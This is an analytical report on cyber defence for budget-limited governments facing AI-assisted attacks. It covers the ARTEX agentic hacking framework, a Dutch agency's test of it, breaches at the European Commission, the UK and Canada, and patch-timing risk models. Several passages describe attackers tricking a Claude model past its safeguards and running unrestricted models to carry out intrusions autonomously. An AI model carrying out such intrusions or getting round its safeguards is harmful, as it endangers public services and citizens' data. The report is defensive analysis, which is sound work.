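# Cyber defence of governments with limited budgets against AI-assisted attacks

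## What does it take to defend a government's networks?

Cyber defence of a government means keeping its computer networks running and keeping outsiders away from the data on them. Those networks carry tax and customs portals, population registers, court timetables, hospital records and ministers' email. Public administration was the most frequent target in the EU in 2025, with 32% of the incidents recorded by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026). The next sectors had 8% each.

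Many governments have far less money or far fewer specialist staff than they need to defend their networks around the clock. This report calls them limited-budget governments, whatever the size of their populations. They now also face AI-assisted attacks, in which an AI model does part of the work of an intrusion, from helping with single steps to carrying out most of them under human direction. An intruder using an AI model still has to get in, spread and do damage, so it helps to understand first how an ordinary intrusion works.

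### One intrusion from start to finish

Suppose a ministry runs a server that lets staff log in from home. Staff have to reach it over the internet, so everyone else can too. A criminal group gets in through a flaw in the server's software, spreads to other machines, copies files, and encrypts the originals, making them unreadable without a key that the group offers to sell. This is a ransomware attack. *Protect your organisation against ransomware*, by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), splits such attacks into three phases (getting in, spreading, and doing the damage) and matches defences to each.

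Before any attack, defenders need to know what systems exist, because they can't patch a server they don't know about. NCSC New Zealand advises organisations to list every service that people can reach from the internet, and warns that the exercise can turn up services that nobody knew about or that staff believed were long gone.

The flaw that lets the group in is a vulnerability, a fault in software or its set-up that an attacker can use. The usual remedy is a patch, a software update that removes the fault. The exposure window is the time between a vulnerability becoming usable by attackers and the defender closing it. To keep it short, NCSC New Zealand sets a baseline of 48 hours for installing security updates, with an emergency procedure for flaws that attackers are already using. Most organisations take much longer. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which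 draws on more than 22,000 breaches from late 2024 to late 2025, the median time to fully fix a critical vulnerability was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on the US government's list of those in active use by attackers. The typical organisation also had 50% more to fix than the year before, which may explain some of the slowdown. Attackers got in through vulnerabilities in 31% of all breaches and 40% of those in public administration.

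Attackers sometimes exploit a zero-day, a vulnerability they can use before its maker knows of it or has a fix. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates that attackers began using vulnerabilities a mean of seven days before the patch came out. A few very early cases can pull that mean earlier, so patching is still useful, but defenders must also plan for an intruder who is already inside.

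Once on the server, the group tries to gain an administrator's powers over the whole network. It moves from machine to machine collecting passwords, often at night and often with the administrators' own tools, which attract less notice. Some of the obstacles to this depend mostly on setting up the network well: barriers between its parts, accounts that open only what their users need, and a second proof of identity on top of the password. The rest depend on people watching the network. Computers keep logs of who connected and which programs ran, but somebody has to collect those logs, set alerts for odd events and follow up the alerts.

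Intruders in Mandiant's 2025 cases went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, and in nearly half of all cases the victim first learned of the intrusion from an outsider. Defenders can have much less than two weeks to respond. In many criminal operations, one group breaks in and passes the access to a second group that does the damage. Kutscher puts the median time between break-in and handover at 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. An alert raised on Friday evening is therefore of little use if nobody reads it until Monday.

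In the last phase, the group copies out the data it wants, slowly, to avoid setting off alarms. It then destroys the backups and encrypts everything else. By this point the defender has little chance of stopping the attack. Recovery depends on whether the ministry keeps copies of its data off the network, where the intruder cannot reach them, and whether anyone has tested restoring from them. Kutscher describes ransomware groups deliberately targeting backup systems so that victims must choose between paying and rebuilding. Even good backups don't protect files that have already been stolen, and the group may ask for a second payment to keep those private.

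Responding well to an attack also takes preparation. NCSC New Zealand advises finding everything the intruders can reach before removing them, since intruders who realise they are about to be removed often do as much harm as they can first. It also recommends keeping the response plan on paper, because the attack may encrypt digital copies.

*Incident Response*, from the US standards institute NIST, classes identifying and protecting systems as general risk management, and only detecting, responding and recovering as incident handling. Staff can do most of the risk management work in office hours, but detection has to continue all night, so thinly staffed governments are likely to struggle with it first.

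### Who does the work

Several bodies share this work. The guide to national cybersecurity strategies from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025) recommends a lead authority close to the top of government, with a clear mandate to draft policy, assign tasks and require reports from everyone else. Ministries and agencies mostly run their own systems, so their IT staff or contractors handle patching and backups.

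A computer emergency response team (CERT), also called a CSIRT or CIRT, warns organisations about threats and helps them handle attacks. Dominioni and Hinkel (2025), in *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation*, distinguish national CERTs from governmental ones. A national CERT coordinates the response for a whole country and is the contact point for foreign teams. Ministries, police and other public bodies get help from a governmental CERT, which may also do the national CERT's job where people and money are short. Staff at a security operations centre (SOC) monitor networks for signs of intrusion. ITU notes that a national CERT may host a SOC for the whole government, so that each ministry doesn't have to build its own.

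Many countries lack even the first of these teams. By Dominioni and Hinkel's count, 96% of European states have a national CERT, compared with 87% in Asia, 71% in the Americas, 59% in Africa and 43% in Oceania. Oceania has fourteen UN member states, so 43% is six of them. Without Australia and New Zealand, only about four of the twelve island states have a CERT. The count also covers only whether a team exists, regardless of its size.

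A CERT can only help with incidents it hears about. Dominioni and Hinkel gathered the views of national teams in a dozen countries and describe lack of trust as a problem everywhere. They say organisations don't report incidents because they worry about their reputation or compete with the CERT for funds.

Private suppliers do much of the remaining work. They write the software and its patches, host the data, and in many places run the systems. Verizon found a third party involved in 36% of public-administration breaches. A supplier with many government clients also concentrates the risk, and ENISA's *Public administration increasingly targeted by DDoS attacks* warns that one compromise of a shared system can spread across many public bodies. A government with few specialists still has good reason to rely on such a supplier, but will find it hard to check the supplier's work.

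### Small, poor, or short of specialists

Discussions of "small states" often conflate a small population, a small budget and a shortage of specialists. Estonia has about 1.4 million people and Singapore about six million, but both are wealthy, run much of public life online and have strong defences. Neither is a limited-budget government in any useful sense, so lessons from them may not apply elsewhere.

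Tuvalu, in the Pacific, has around 10,000 people. A donor can pay for equipment and training for a country that size, but if the two people who know how to run the equipment take jobs in Auckland, the country loses most of its defence. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has more than 100 million people and one of the lowest average incomes in the world. It has far more graduates to recruit, but also far more offices to protect and other urgent demands on its budget. Extra money for salaries would probably help more there than in Tuvalu, which has few people to hire.

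Those other claims came up at a panel in Oslo, recorded in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #3 Cyberdefense and AI in Developing Economies* (2025). Luis Adrián Salazar, a former technology minister of Costa Rica, told the panel that developing countries are focused on poverty and access to water, not on artificial intelligence. The panellists disagreed about many things, including whether AI had made existing national strategies obsolete, but agreed that a shortage of skilled people was the main constraint. This is the opinion of a few experts, and nobody has measured it. It is consistent with ITU (2021), which lists funding as one need of a national response team alongside staff, training, processes, technology, partnerships and law, so a government can fund a team and still lack most of what it needs.

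State and local governments in rich countries can share these limits. ENISA (2025) counted 586 publicly reported incidents against EU public bodies in 2024, and 24% of them hit local bodies, most often municipalities. The mix of incidents was also more harmful for local bodies, with intrusions making up 58%, compared with about a third across public administration as a whole. Local governments can be easy targets even in countries with good national defences. Estonia's are among the better ones in Europe, but the Estonian municipality of Kehra lost residents' data in one of these incidents.

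### Who attacks governments, and what they want

Criminal groups want money, and they divide the work of getting it. CERT.br, Brazil's national CERT, describes operators who create the ransomware, affiliates who carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom, and access brokers who break into networks and sell access to them. Being small and poor gives a government little protection, even though NCSC New Zealand observes that ransomware groups concentrate on victims they expect to pay most. ENISA judges the ransomware attacks it saw on European public bodies to be opportunistic, and a broker who comes across an unpatched server can sell access to it whoever owns it. A government that cannot restore its own systems is also under heavy pressure to pay. If no ransom is paid, criminals can sell the data, sometimes for very little. One seller offered archives of Greek police mailboxes for 200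 dollars.

State intelligence services want to collect information and keep their access to the network. They might seek a small state's position in a negotiation, its correspondence with larger allies or the records of particular citizens. In Mandiant's espionage cases, the median time before discovery was 122 days. Spies favour routers and similar equipment at the edge of the network, which usually can't run monitoring software. Kutscher mentions one hidden program that stayed in place for nearly 400 days. Organisations commonly delete their logs after 90 days, so a government may eventually find the intruder but never learn how they got in or what they took.

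Activists want attention, and they usually seek it through distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with traffic until real visitors cannot use it. One pro-Russian group, NoName057(16), claimed responsibility for 46% of such attacks on EU public bodies in 2024, and ENISA links the peaks to European decisions on support for Ukraine. Most of the attacks were short, and they seldom did serious harm. ENISA judges that they are partly meant to weaken public confidence in the institutions, so a small state that takes a side in a foreign conflict can expect some.

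ENISA and Verizon give different pictures of who attacks governments because they count different things. ENISA attributes 82% of the events it recorded against public administrations in 2025 to ideologically driven DDoS attacks. Verizon counts only confirmed disclosures of data, which a DDoS attack almost never causes. It finds a financial motive in 69% of public administration breaches, espionage in 33% and ideology in only 2% (a breach can have more than one motive). ENISA's earlier figures for the sector also came from public reports, which are more likely to include the attacks that activists advertise than those that spies hide. The breach figures are the better guide for a government deciding where to spend limited money, but insiders had a part in 44% of those breaches, many of them through mistakes such as sending letters to the wrong person.

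### Where AI models come in

All of these attackers can now hand some of the work to a language model, a program trained on text and computer code. It can write software, interpret error messages and suggest what to try next. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers usually keep these models on their own computers, so they can refuse requests, look for misuse and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download and run. After that, the developer cannot control or recall it.

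A language model by itself only produces text. An agentic attack framework is software that lets it act by connecting it to ordinary hacking tools. The model proposes a step, the framework carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. A person may approve each step or only check in occasionally. Defenders can build a similar loop to read logs overnight or to search their software for vulnerabilities before attackers find them.

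## What has AI changed in attacks on governments?

The first well-documented intrusions run mostly by an AI model date from 2025. That autumn Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. Anthropic suspected that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, the AI mapped the targets' exposed systems, exploited vulnerabilities, moved through networks and analysed what it found. The attackers had to trick the model past its safeguards, and only a few of the attacks worked.

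One campaign with few successes is weak evidence for the claim by Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, that the campaign "completely changes the dynamics of cyberwarfare". The attackers were also using Anthropic's service, so Anthropic could spot them and close their accounts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre was more modest in its assessment of AI and cyber threats up to 2027. It judged it highly likely that AI tools would help a wider range of attackers break into networks. That forecast came true in the second half of 2026, largely through one free program, ARTEX.

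### ARTEX and its copies

ARTEX is an agentic attack framework that a developer using the name Autumn-27 published on GitHub in the summer of 2026 (most accounts date this to July, one to August). The Wall Street Journal has identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese engineer. The stated purpose was penetration testing, in which an organisation has someone break into its own systems to find weaknesses, but a tool that does this well is just as useful to someone who doesn't have permission.

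The operator of ARTEX, a tool that automates cyberattacks, types a goal in ordinary language and has little to do after that. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that ARTEX works with any language model, including Claude and OpenAI's GPT. But the FBI mostly found Chinese models in the copies that attackers were running, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, and saw little sign of safeguards in them.

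In 2025, Anthropic could shut GTG-1002 out, but no developer can do that to an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. Other attackers use AI services at someone else's expense. Amazon found groups with links to China using ARTEX to steal login details for AI services, then using the stolen accounts to run the AI that found more login details.

On 8 October the developer closed the source code and publicly denied responsibility for the attacks, but by then people had copied ARTEX more than 12,000 times, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026). Modified versions still circulate, and the FBI also mentions a commercial one. The security firm Censys found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels reachable from the internet and expects many more behind firewalls. Some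 of those copies and panels presumably belong to legitimate testers, so neither number is a count of attackers.

ARTEX also has competitors. The Canadian Centre linked about 46% of the infrastructure behind AI-enabled hacking tools worldwide to ARTEX, 28% to CyberStrikeAI and 14% to PentAGI. These are shares of infrastructure rather than of attacks, but they suggest that attackers would have plenty of other tools without ARTEX.

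Government agencies issued a series of warnings over the same months. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, said AI would transform attack and defence within months, not years. In September NCSC-NL's *AI is accelerating and amplifying threats*, a joint statement by seven Dutch bodies including the police and both intelligence services, urged senior leaders to make cybersecurity a priority. Canada issued a bulletin in late October and an advisory on 21 November, and the FBI issued its alert on 13 November. On 24 November the UK agency reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

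### The Dutch test

The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre tested ARTEX and published the results on 27 November in a report, *AI-gestuurde frameworks voor offensieve doeleinden* ("AI-driven frameworks for offensive purposes"). YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) describes the design.

The agency set up two targets on isolated virtual machines, which are simulated computers kept apart from real systems. It connected ARTEX to a version of GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, without the safety restrictions. The researchers accessed this model through an outside provider rather than running it themselves. They then instructed ARTEX to deface each target in turn.

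One target was a training website with deliberate flaws. ARTEX got past the login and defaced the site in about a minute, for less than €0.20. This result isn't very informative, because the site exists for people to break into.

The other target was a server running a two-month-old release of GitLab, a program that companies and public bodies use to store their source code. The release had publicly known vulnerabilities, and ARTEX took over the server in about 35 minutes for about €2. This target is much more realistic, because Verizon's median of 43 days to fix a critical vulnerability implies that many organisations run software about this far out of date.

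The numbers still need some care:

- The 35 minutes began once the version number was known. ARTEX had trouble working out the exact version, which a real attacker would usually have to do first.
- The €2 covers only the AI processing. It leaves out the operator's time, the computers and the work of setting everything up.
- The agency used one release of ARTEX, one model and two targets, so the test can't give a success rate.
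- An isolated machine has no staff who might notice the attack and cut it off.

The agency calls the set-up simple and says results in real attacks are mixed. Timing a skilled person with ordinary tools on the same server would help show how much the AI contributed.

Even so, I̶t would be a mistake to dismiss the result because real attacks often fail.

Suppose an attacker tries to break into 1,000 outdated servers at €2 per attempt, and only 1% of the attempts succeed. The attacker gets ten break-ins for €2,000. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, one modest ransom could cover the full €20,000. A high failure rate therefore gives victims little protection when attempts are this cheap.

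### What governments have confirmed

News reports tend to blur three claims that need separate evidence. The weakest is that defenders detected suspicious activity, such as someone probing a website. The second is that an outsider got in, which is a breach, and the third is that the outsider also took data. In the official statements below, no government confirms that attackers using AI stole its data.

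The European Commission saw the first signs of the attack on 22 October but confirmed it only on 19 November, after POLITICO had reported it. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it had temporarily taken down several applications and since restored most of them (Cameron, 2026, *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*). Some were still offline almost a month after the attack began (KSL, *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says*). The disruption reportedly lasted more than ten days and affected payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation.

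Regnier did not name the tool, but POLITICO reported that CERT-EU, the response team for EU institutions, had identified it as ARTEX. Arghire (2026), in *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services*, writes that the Commission has no evidence of a data breach. But Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, writes only that investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting staff broadly, and that the Commission had notified the individuals who were affected. By Martin's account, there may have been a small breach.

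On 26 November, an attack hit the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits. The department took its online services down as a precaution and had not restored them by 1 December, though payments continued. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that some of the affected systems held personal data, but the department had found "no evidence of customer data loss" so far. This is only mildly reassuring, because investigators can easily miss a theft in the first few days. Officials had not explained how the attackers got in.

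The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) disclosed several weeks of unauthorised activity inside government networks, which "appears" to come from attackers using AI-enabled tools. The same day, the foreign minister, Anita Anand, announced that someone had broken into NEXCOL, Canada's online system for export controls. Her ministry learned of the breach on 25 November, took the system offline and restored it on 28 November. Anand told officials to contact affected users.

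Neither announcement establishes that AI was used to steal export records. *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (Markovic, 2026) reports that officials found the NEXCOL breach after they detected the wider activity, so a connection is plausible. But Anand's quoted remarks don't mention AI or establish whether the intruders copied anything.

The evidence from other countries is thinner. Italy and Switzerland warned in late November of autonomous AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure organisations, but these warnings were not reports of breaches at their own ministries. The Czech Digital and Information Agency described an attempted attack on a portal. In the US, the Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN, took some systems offline after unauthorised access to a few of them, but Markovic reports no link to AI.

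Greig describes several attacks involving ARTEX on financial firms in South Korea and Japan, which caused national scandals in both countries. Banks usually spend heavily on security and answer to strict regulators, so a ministry with two IT staff should not expect to do better against attackers with ARTEX.

In Brussels, London and Ottawa, defenders caused much of the disruption by switching systems off. That can be the right decision, but a government then needs staff who can check the systems and bring them back.

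### How investigators infer the use of AI

The British case shows how uncertain the "AI" label can be. Prime Minister Andy Burnham first told a parliamentary committee that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated AI tools, then said later in the same answer that "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack" (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Downing Street said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI. Nobody explained whether AI had helped human hackers or run the intrusion itself.

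Speed alone is weak evidence that an attack used AI, because ordinary scripts are also fast. Mandiant found that in 2025, before ARTEX existed, the median time for one criminal group to give another access to a hacked network was 22 seconds.

Traces of a particular tool are better evidence. ARTEX numbers its job files in a recognisable format, which helped investigators identify it as the likely tool in a breach of the Dutch volunteer group DIVD. Defenders can also recognise servers that run ARTEX, which is how the Canadian Centre knows that some have been targeting Canadian organisations for months. The Centre stresses that this targeting doesn't show that any organisation was breached.

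AI developers have a third kind of evidence, their own customer records. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Such records can show in detail what attackers asked for. But these cover only one company's models, and the FBI's findings suggest most ARTEX users prefer models from elsewhere.

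Several things could make AI-assisted attacks look more common than they are. Noisy tools are easier to notice than quiet intruders. Security companies have a commercial reason to emphasise AI, and ministers may find it less embarrassing to blame advanced AI than an old, unpatched server. *Rapport OM, logbestanden en nieuwe lekken in Citrix* (Lahousse, 2026) reviewed one week of incidents in October and found traces of AI agents at South Korean banks, but the most damaging break-ins that week used ordinary routes.

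The strongest official claim is the Dutch agency's statement that attackers use such tools in a majority of current incidents. The agency can only describe incidents it knows about, and tools that leave obvious traces are likely to be overrepresented among them. The claim may be right, but establishing it would require a count of all incidents, with and without AI.

Other biases work in the opposite direction. An attacker who asks a model to write one script or polish one email may leave no sign of the model's use on the victim's network. The Dutch government's annual threat assessment, NCTV's *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2026* (2026), warns that some attacks on Dutch organisations still go undetected. Even known attacks can be hard to reconstruct. Lahousse reports that the Dutch intelligence services and cybersecurity agency asked organisations to keep their logs for at least six months,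 because victims often had none to hand over.

If organisations in the Netherlands struggle to produce logs, governments with far fewer specialists will struggle more. Nearly all the public cases come from wealthy countries with capable agencies, probably mainly because poorer governments are less able to detect and publicise attacks.

### Old techniques at a new price

The agencies agree that attackers are mostly using familiar methods. The UK NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) states that none of the weaknesses are new and that the AI agents' tools give a typical attacker no new capability. *5 vragen over de opkomst van ai en cyberaanvallen* (Van der Beek, 2026) reports a similar view from Daniel Kapellmann Zafra of Google's threat intelligence group, who says AI speeds up existing techniques and doesn't create "super malware". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's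 *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) states that people still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation. It identifies the ability to link the steps together and repeat them across many targets as new.

The best-known evidence on speed comes from Storm-0940, a Chinese group that used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. In the quickest cases, it went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. The FBI gives the same figure in very similar words, so both reports may well describe the same intrusions. Canada and the Netherlands both say that work that once took days can now take minutes, but they base this on expert judgement rather than measurement.

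There is a stronger case that AI has increased the scale of attacks. The Dutch agency compares one operator with ARTEX to a team attacking several targets at once. The software can run without breaks, and it works through every account and entry point it finds. Amazon also found small groups running more simultaneous campaigns than they could before. The Canadian Centre had already warned about state-backed Chinese groups using automated scanning in large campaigns. Now a small criminal group can attempt something similar.

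There is less direct evidence about whether AI lowers the skill attackers need. The FBI says that people with "minimal technical expertise" can use ARTEX for complex operations against many targets. That is plausible given how the software works, but the best-documented user is a state-linked group, and many other attacks remain unattributed. Security specialists ran the Dutch test, so it doesn't show what beginners could do. A good experiment would be to give ARTEX to beginners and see how far they get.

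Scale is probably the most important of these changes for a government with a limited budget. Suppose a small country's land registry has an old server with a known flaw. A skilled human attacker might never have bothered with it, because richer victims were a better use of their time. But an attacker has little reason to skip the server if checking it costs a few euros and takes no human effort. Richard Horne, head of the UK agency, similarly says that attackers can now find and exploit, at scale, weaknesses that organisations used to tolerate. The FBI adds that ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems, such as old services and supplier portals, and understaffed governments tend to have many of these.

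These tools are noisy, which gives defenders one advantage. ARTEX, for example, makes many attempts, which set off alarms. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the UK agency considers the tools easy to detect for now. However, the Canadian Centre specifies that "sophisticated cyber defenders" can detect the activity. A ministry whose networks nobody monitors at night benefits much less. Amazon executives told DiMolfetta (2026), in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*, that attackers can blend in even when their tools leave recognisable traces. The Canadian Centre expects the attacks to become quieter as the technology improves.

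David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the UK agency, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Chismon and colleagues also wrote that good basic security would have prevented nearly everything the agency has seen. Both views can be true, because a well-run organisation can stop most current attacks, while one already behind on its patches has less time to catch up.

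The reassurance that there is "nothing new" may not last. In early December the UK's NCSC published another post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), about the progress of frontier models. It is consistent with the agency's November advice, which concerned the tools attackers use today, often with cheap open-weight models. Tests of restricted frontier models suggest that the best AI can do considerably more. If cheap models catch up, attackers could gain new techniques as well as more speed.

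## Where does a small defence budget run out?

Good basic security would have stopped most of the attacks that the UK's cyber agency has seen. But it has a minimum cost, which depends only partly on the size of the country.

Some security costs grow with the size of a government, but others barely change. A ministry with twice as many laptops pays for about twice as many software licences. But somebody has to read the alerts at three in the morning whether they come from 500 machines or 50,000. An island's population register needs security updates as promptly as a large country's does, and somebody has to understand the software well enough to install them. Working out how to detect a new kind of attack takes about as long for ten servers as for a thousand. A small government can't spread these costs over as many offices and taxpayers as a large one can.

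### Six people for one chair

The clearest fixed cost is keeping one analyst at a screen at all times. Suppose an analyst on a 40-hour contract loses seven weeks a year to leave and public holidays, two to sickness, two to training, and the equivalent of another two to meetings and handovers. That leaves 39 weeks, or 1,560 hours a year, which averages 30 hours a week. A week has 168 hours, so one seat needs five to six analysts (168 ÷ 30 = 5.6).

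One analyst per shift is the bare minimum, because an analyst alone at night can't easily investigate one alert while watching for the next. Adding a second analyst to each shift brings the total to about eleven people. None of them patches servers, tests backups or answers hospitals' calls for help.

A team this small is also vulnerable when someone leaves. If one of six analysts resigns, the other five cover 150 hours a week, leaving 18 hours, or about two nights, unmonitored. One departure would cause little disruption at a centre with 60 analysts.

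In Tuvalu, six analysts would be one resident in every 1,700. The same share of the British population would be about 40,000 people.

National teams can be small even in rich countries. The Irish government put the staff of its National Cyber Security Centre at 25 in July 2021, two months after ransomware crippled the country's health service. On the arithmetic above, 25 people could fill four seats around the clock if they did nothing else, but a national centre has plenty of other work. A national CERT of five people could not keep even one seat filled.

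Most small teams therefore work office hours and keep someone on call, which is far cheaper than round-the-clock staffing. This only works if the alert wakes someone who knows what to do.

### The night of the DIVD breach

A breach at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) shows what can happen between an alert and a response. DIVD is a largely volunteer-run group that looks for security holes in other people's systems and warns the owners. On 21 September 2026 an attacker, probably using ARTEX, broke into its network through its helpdesk software, Zammad.

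YAC News gives the times of the main events. Its times for the alert and for when a person first looked at it come from the forensic report by Merlon Security, the company that investigated. All times are in UTC, two hours behind Dutch time.

| Event | Time (UTC) | Time since break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker breaks in | 21 September, 19:27 | – |
| Monitoring raises an alert | 21 September, 19:43 | 16 minutes |
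| A volunteer first looks at the alert | 22 September, 03:04 | 7 hours 37 minutes |
| DIVD contains the attacker | 22 September, 23:24 | 27 hours 57 minutes |

YAC News puts the total at about 26 hours, but its own timestamps add up to about 28.

Faster patching would not have kept this attacker out. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* that the attacker used two zero-days, so there was no patch to install. A night shift would not have saved the first server either, because the AI agent took full control of it within seconds, before stealing data and moving on to other services, according to Paganini (2026) in *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds*. An analyst who read the alert at 19:43 could at best have limited what the agent did next.

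DIVD's alert went unread for seven hours and 21 minutes, and the AI agent there might have done a lot of damage in that time. Palo Alto Networks studied other attacks in which an AI agent took over from a human partway through. *AI agenten bij Vlaamse gemeenten en het DIVD* ("AI agents at Flemish municipalities and DIVD") (Lahousse, 2026) reports that in some of them the median time between commands fell from 23.9 seconds to 1.4. An agent working steadily at the faster pace could issue nearly 19,000 commands while DIVD's alert went unread, compared with about 1,100 for the human. This is only a rough guide to what the agent at DIVD did, but it shows why an unread alert is more dangerous than it used to be.

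The alert went unread for only about a quarter of the 28 hours, however. Containment took more than 20 hours after someone first looked at it. DIVD would have needed night staff to shorten the first delay, and people who could work out where the intruder had gone and cut off the right systems to shorten the second. A government that pays six junior analysts to watch screens may still lack people with those skills.

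DIVD is in some ways better placed than a small ministry. Its members are specialists, and its monitoring worked within minutes. Even 28 hours is short compared with the median of 14 days that intruders went unnoticed in Mandiant's 2025 cases, although noisy tools like ARTEX are easier to spot. Few governments publish as much about their own failures as DIVD did. Its response team, DIVD CSIRT, published a first post about the breach two days after containing it and a fuller disclosure in November.

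DIVD also had plenty of people on paper, with 172 volunteers at the end of 2025. But volunteers have jobs and need sleep, so at any given moment none of them may be on duty. Turnover was also high. Forty volunteers left during 2025, about a quarter of those there at the start of the year.

Analysts on duty also need monitoring data from the systems they defend. In the summer of 2025, attackers got into the Dutch public prosecution service through a zero-day in its Citrix NetScaler equipment, which handles connections from outside. Lahousse reports that an official committee found the service had no monitoring on those systems. The attackers had installed a backdoor by 19 June 2025 at the latest. A fully staffed night shift would have seen nothing, because the compromised equipment produced no alerts. Since a rich country left this gap in its prosecution service, poorer ones presumably have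 many like it.

### What a longer exposure window costs

Known vulnerabilities are different because defenders can close them if they patch in time. A simple model, using numbers invented for illustration, shows how the number of attacks and the speed of patching combine.

Suppose a government has n systems exposed to the internet. Attackers break into each one at an average rate of λ per day while it is vulnerable, and the government takes W days to close the hole (W is the exposure window). The expected number of break-ins during the window is n × λ × W. If break-ins happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of having none at all is exp(−nλW). The chance of at least one compromise is therefore:

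**1 − exp(−nλW)**

If λ is 0.0001 per system per day, a single vulnerable system lasts 10,000 days on average, or about 27 years. Across 200 such systems, attackers succeed once every 50 days on average. With a window of 30 days, the chance of at least one compromise is 45%.

If AI made attacks so cheap that λ rose fivefold, the chance would rise to 95%. The government would have to cut the window from 30 days to six to get back to 45%.

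| Exposure window | Chance of compromise at the original attack rate | Chance at five times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 58% | 99% |
| 30 days | 45% | 95% |
| 6 days | 11% | 45% |
| 2 days | 4% | 18% |

The first row uses Verizon's median time to fix a critical vulnerability, and the last uses the 48 hours that New Zealand's cyber agency recommends. Even a government that meets the New Zealand standard faces more than four times the risk it faced before. A government that takes 43 days was already likely to suffer at least one break-in, and that becomes almost certain. The main change is in its expected number of break-ins, which rises from about one to more than four.

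The result depends only on the product of the three numbers, so taking four-fifths of the exposed systems off the internet would help as much as patching five times faster. This matters for a government that can't hire more people to install patches but can switch off servers it no longer needs.

Nobody has measured how much λ has risen, so a fivefold rise remains an assumption. According to Lahousse, Switzerland's cyber agency found that the number of attack agents reachable from the internet had nearly doubled since October, but that is a count of tools rather than break-ins.

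The rate can be very high for badly secured systems, judging by one criminal's records. The security company SOCRadar obtained data from a server used by a French-speaking criminal known as BabidiGhost. His AI agent attacked 19,979 installations of Metabase, a program for analysing data, and took over 1,093 of them, or about one in 18. It used no zero-days, and by his own accounts the AI model cost about 27 dollars, or two and a half cents per successful break-in. These attacks all targeted one product, so the success rate is weak evidence about a typical government server. But a λ of 0.0001 would be far too low for any office that ran one of the vulnerable installations that month.

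### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest simplification is that it treats break-ins as independent. Governments often run the same software in many places, so one flaw can expose all of those systems on the same day. In the model, each server has only a 0.3% chance of being compromised within 30 days. If all 200 servers could only be compromised together, the chance of any compromise would also be 0.3%, but the government would lose all 200 at once. The average number of losses is the same in both cases, but few governments could recover from losing every server together. Real networks are somewhere between these two cases.

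In October 2026, many organisations in the Netherlands and Belgium took websites offline because of two critical vulnerabilities in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. *Websites uit voorzorg offline door lek in PHP* ("Websites offline as a precaution because of a PHP flaw"; Lahousse, 2026) reports that the vulnerabilities' reference numbers began circulating at about 17:00 on 20 October, before the planned announcement. The PHP team promised a fix for 16:00 the next day, and the organisations disconnected vulnerable sites rather than leave them online for 23 hours. In the Netherlands, this affected the national login system DigiD, the government's portal for citizens, the lower house of parliament's website, hospitals' sites and a system for managing medication in nursing homes. In Belgium, sites of the Flemish government went offline.

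Disconnecting sites brings the exposure window close to zero without a patch, but citizens lose the service in the meantime. It also requires staff who hear the news that evening, know which sites use PHP and have the authority to switch them off. A government without such staff would probably have left its sites running, perhaps without knowing they were at risk.

The model also assumes that attackers pick targets at random. That fairly describes a criminal scanning the internet for any vulnerable system. But an intelligence service that wants the foreign ministry's email will keep looking after the ministry closes one hole, perhaps trying another server, a stolen password or a supplier. Patching still makes the service's work harder, but cutting W by four-fifths will cut the risk from such an attacker by much less than that.

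Attack rates also change during the window. If most attacks come in the first few days, fixing a flaw on day six instead of day 30 helps less than the table implies. For some flaws, the window opens before a patch exists. If attacks begin a week before the patch is released, as in Mandiant's average, the ministry cannot meet the six-day target, however quickly its team patches.

The model counts a defaced website and a stolen population register as one compromise each, but a government with few staff should care a great deal about the difference. It may be sensible to leave a tourism website vulnerable for a month if that lets staff patch the tax system in two days.

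### Why the window is hard to shorten

Installing a patch can take minutes, but staff spend most of the exposure window finding the affected system, deciding who should patch it, checking that the update won't break anything, and getting permission to interrupt the service.

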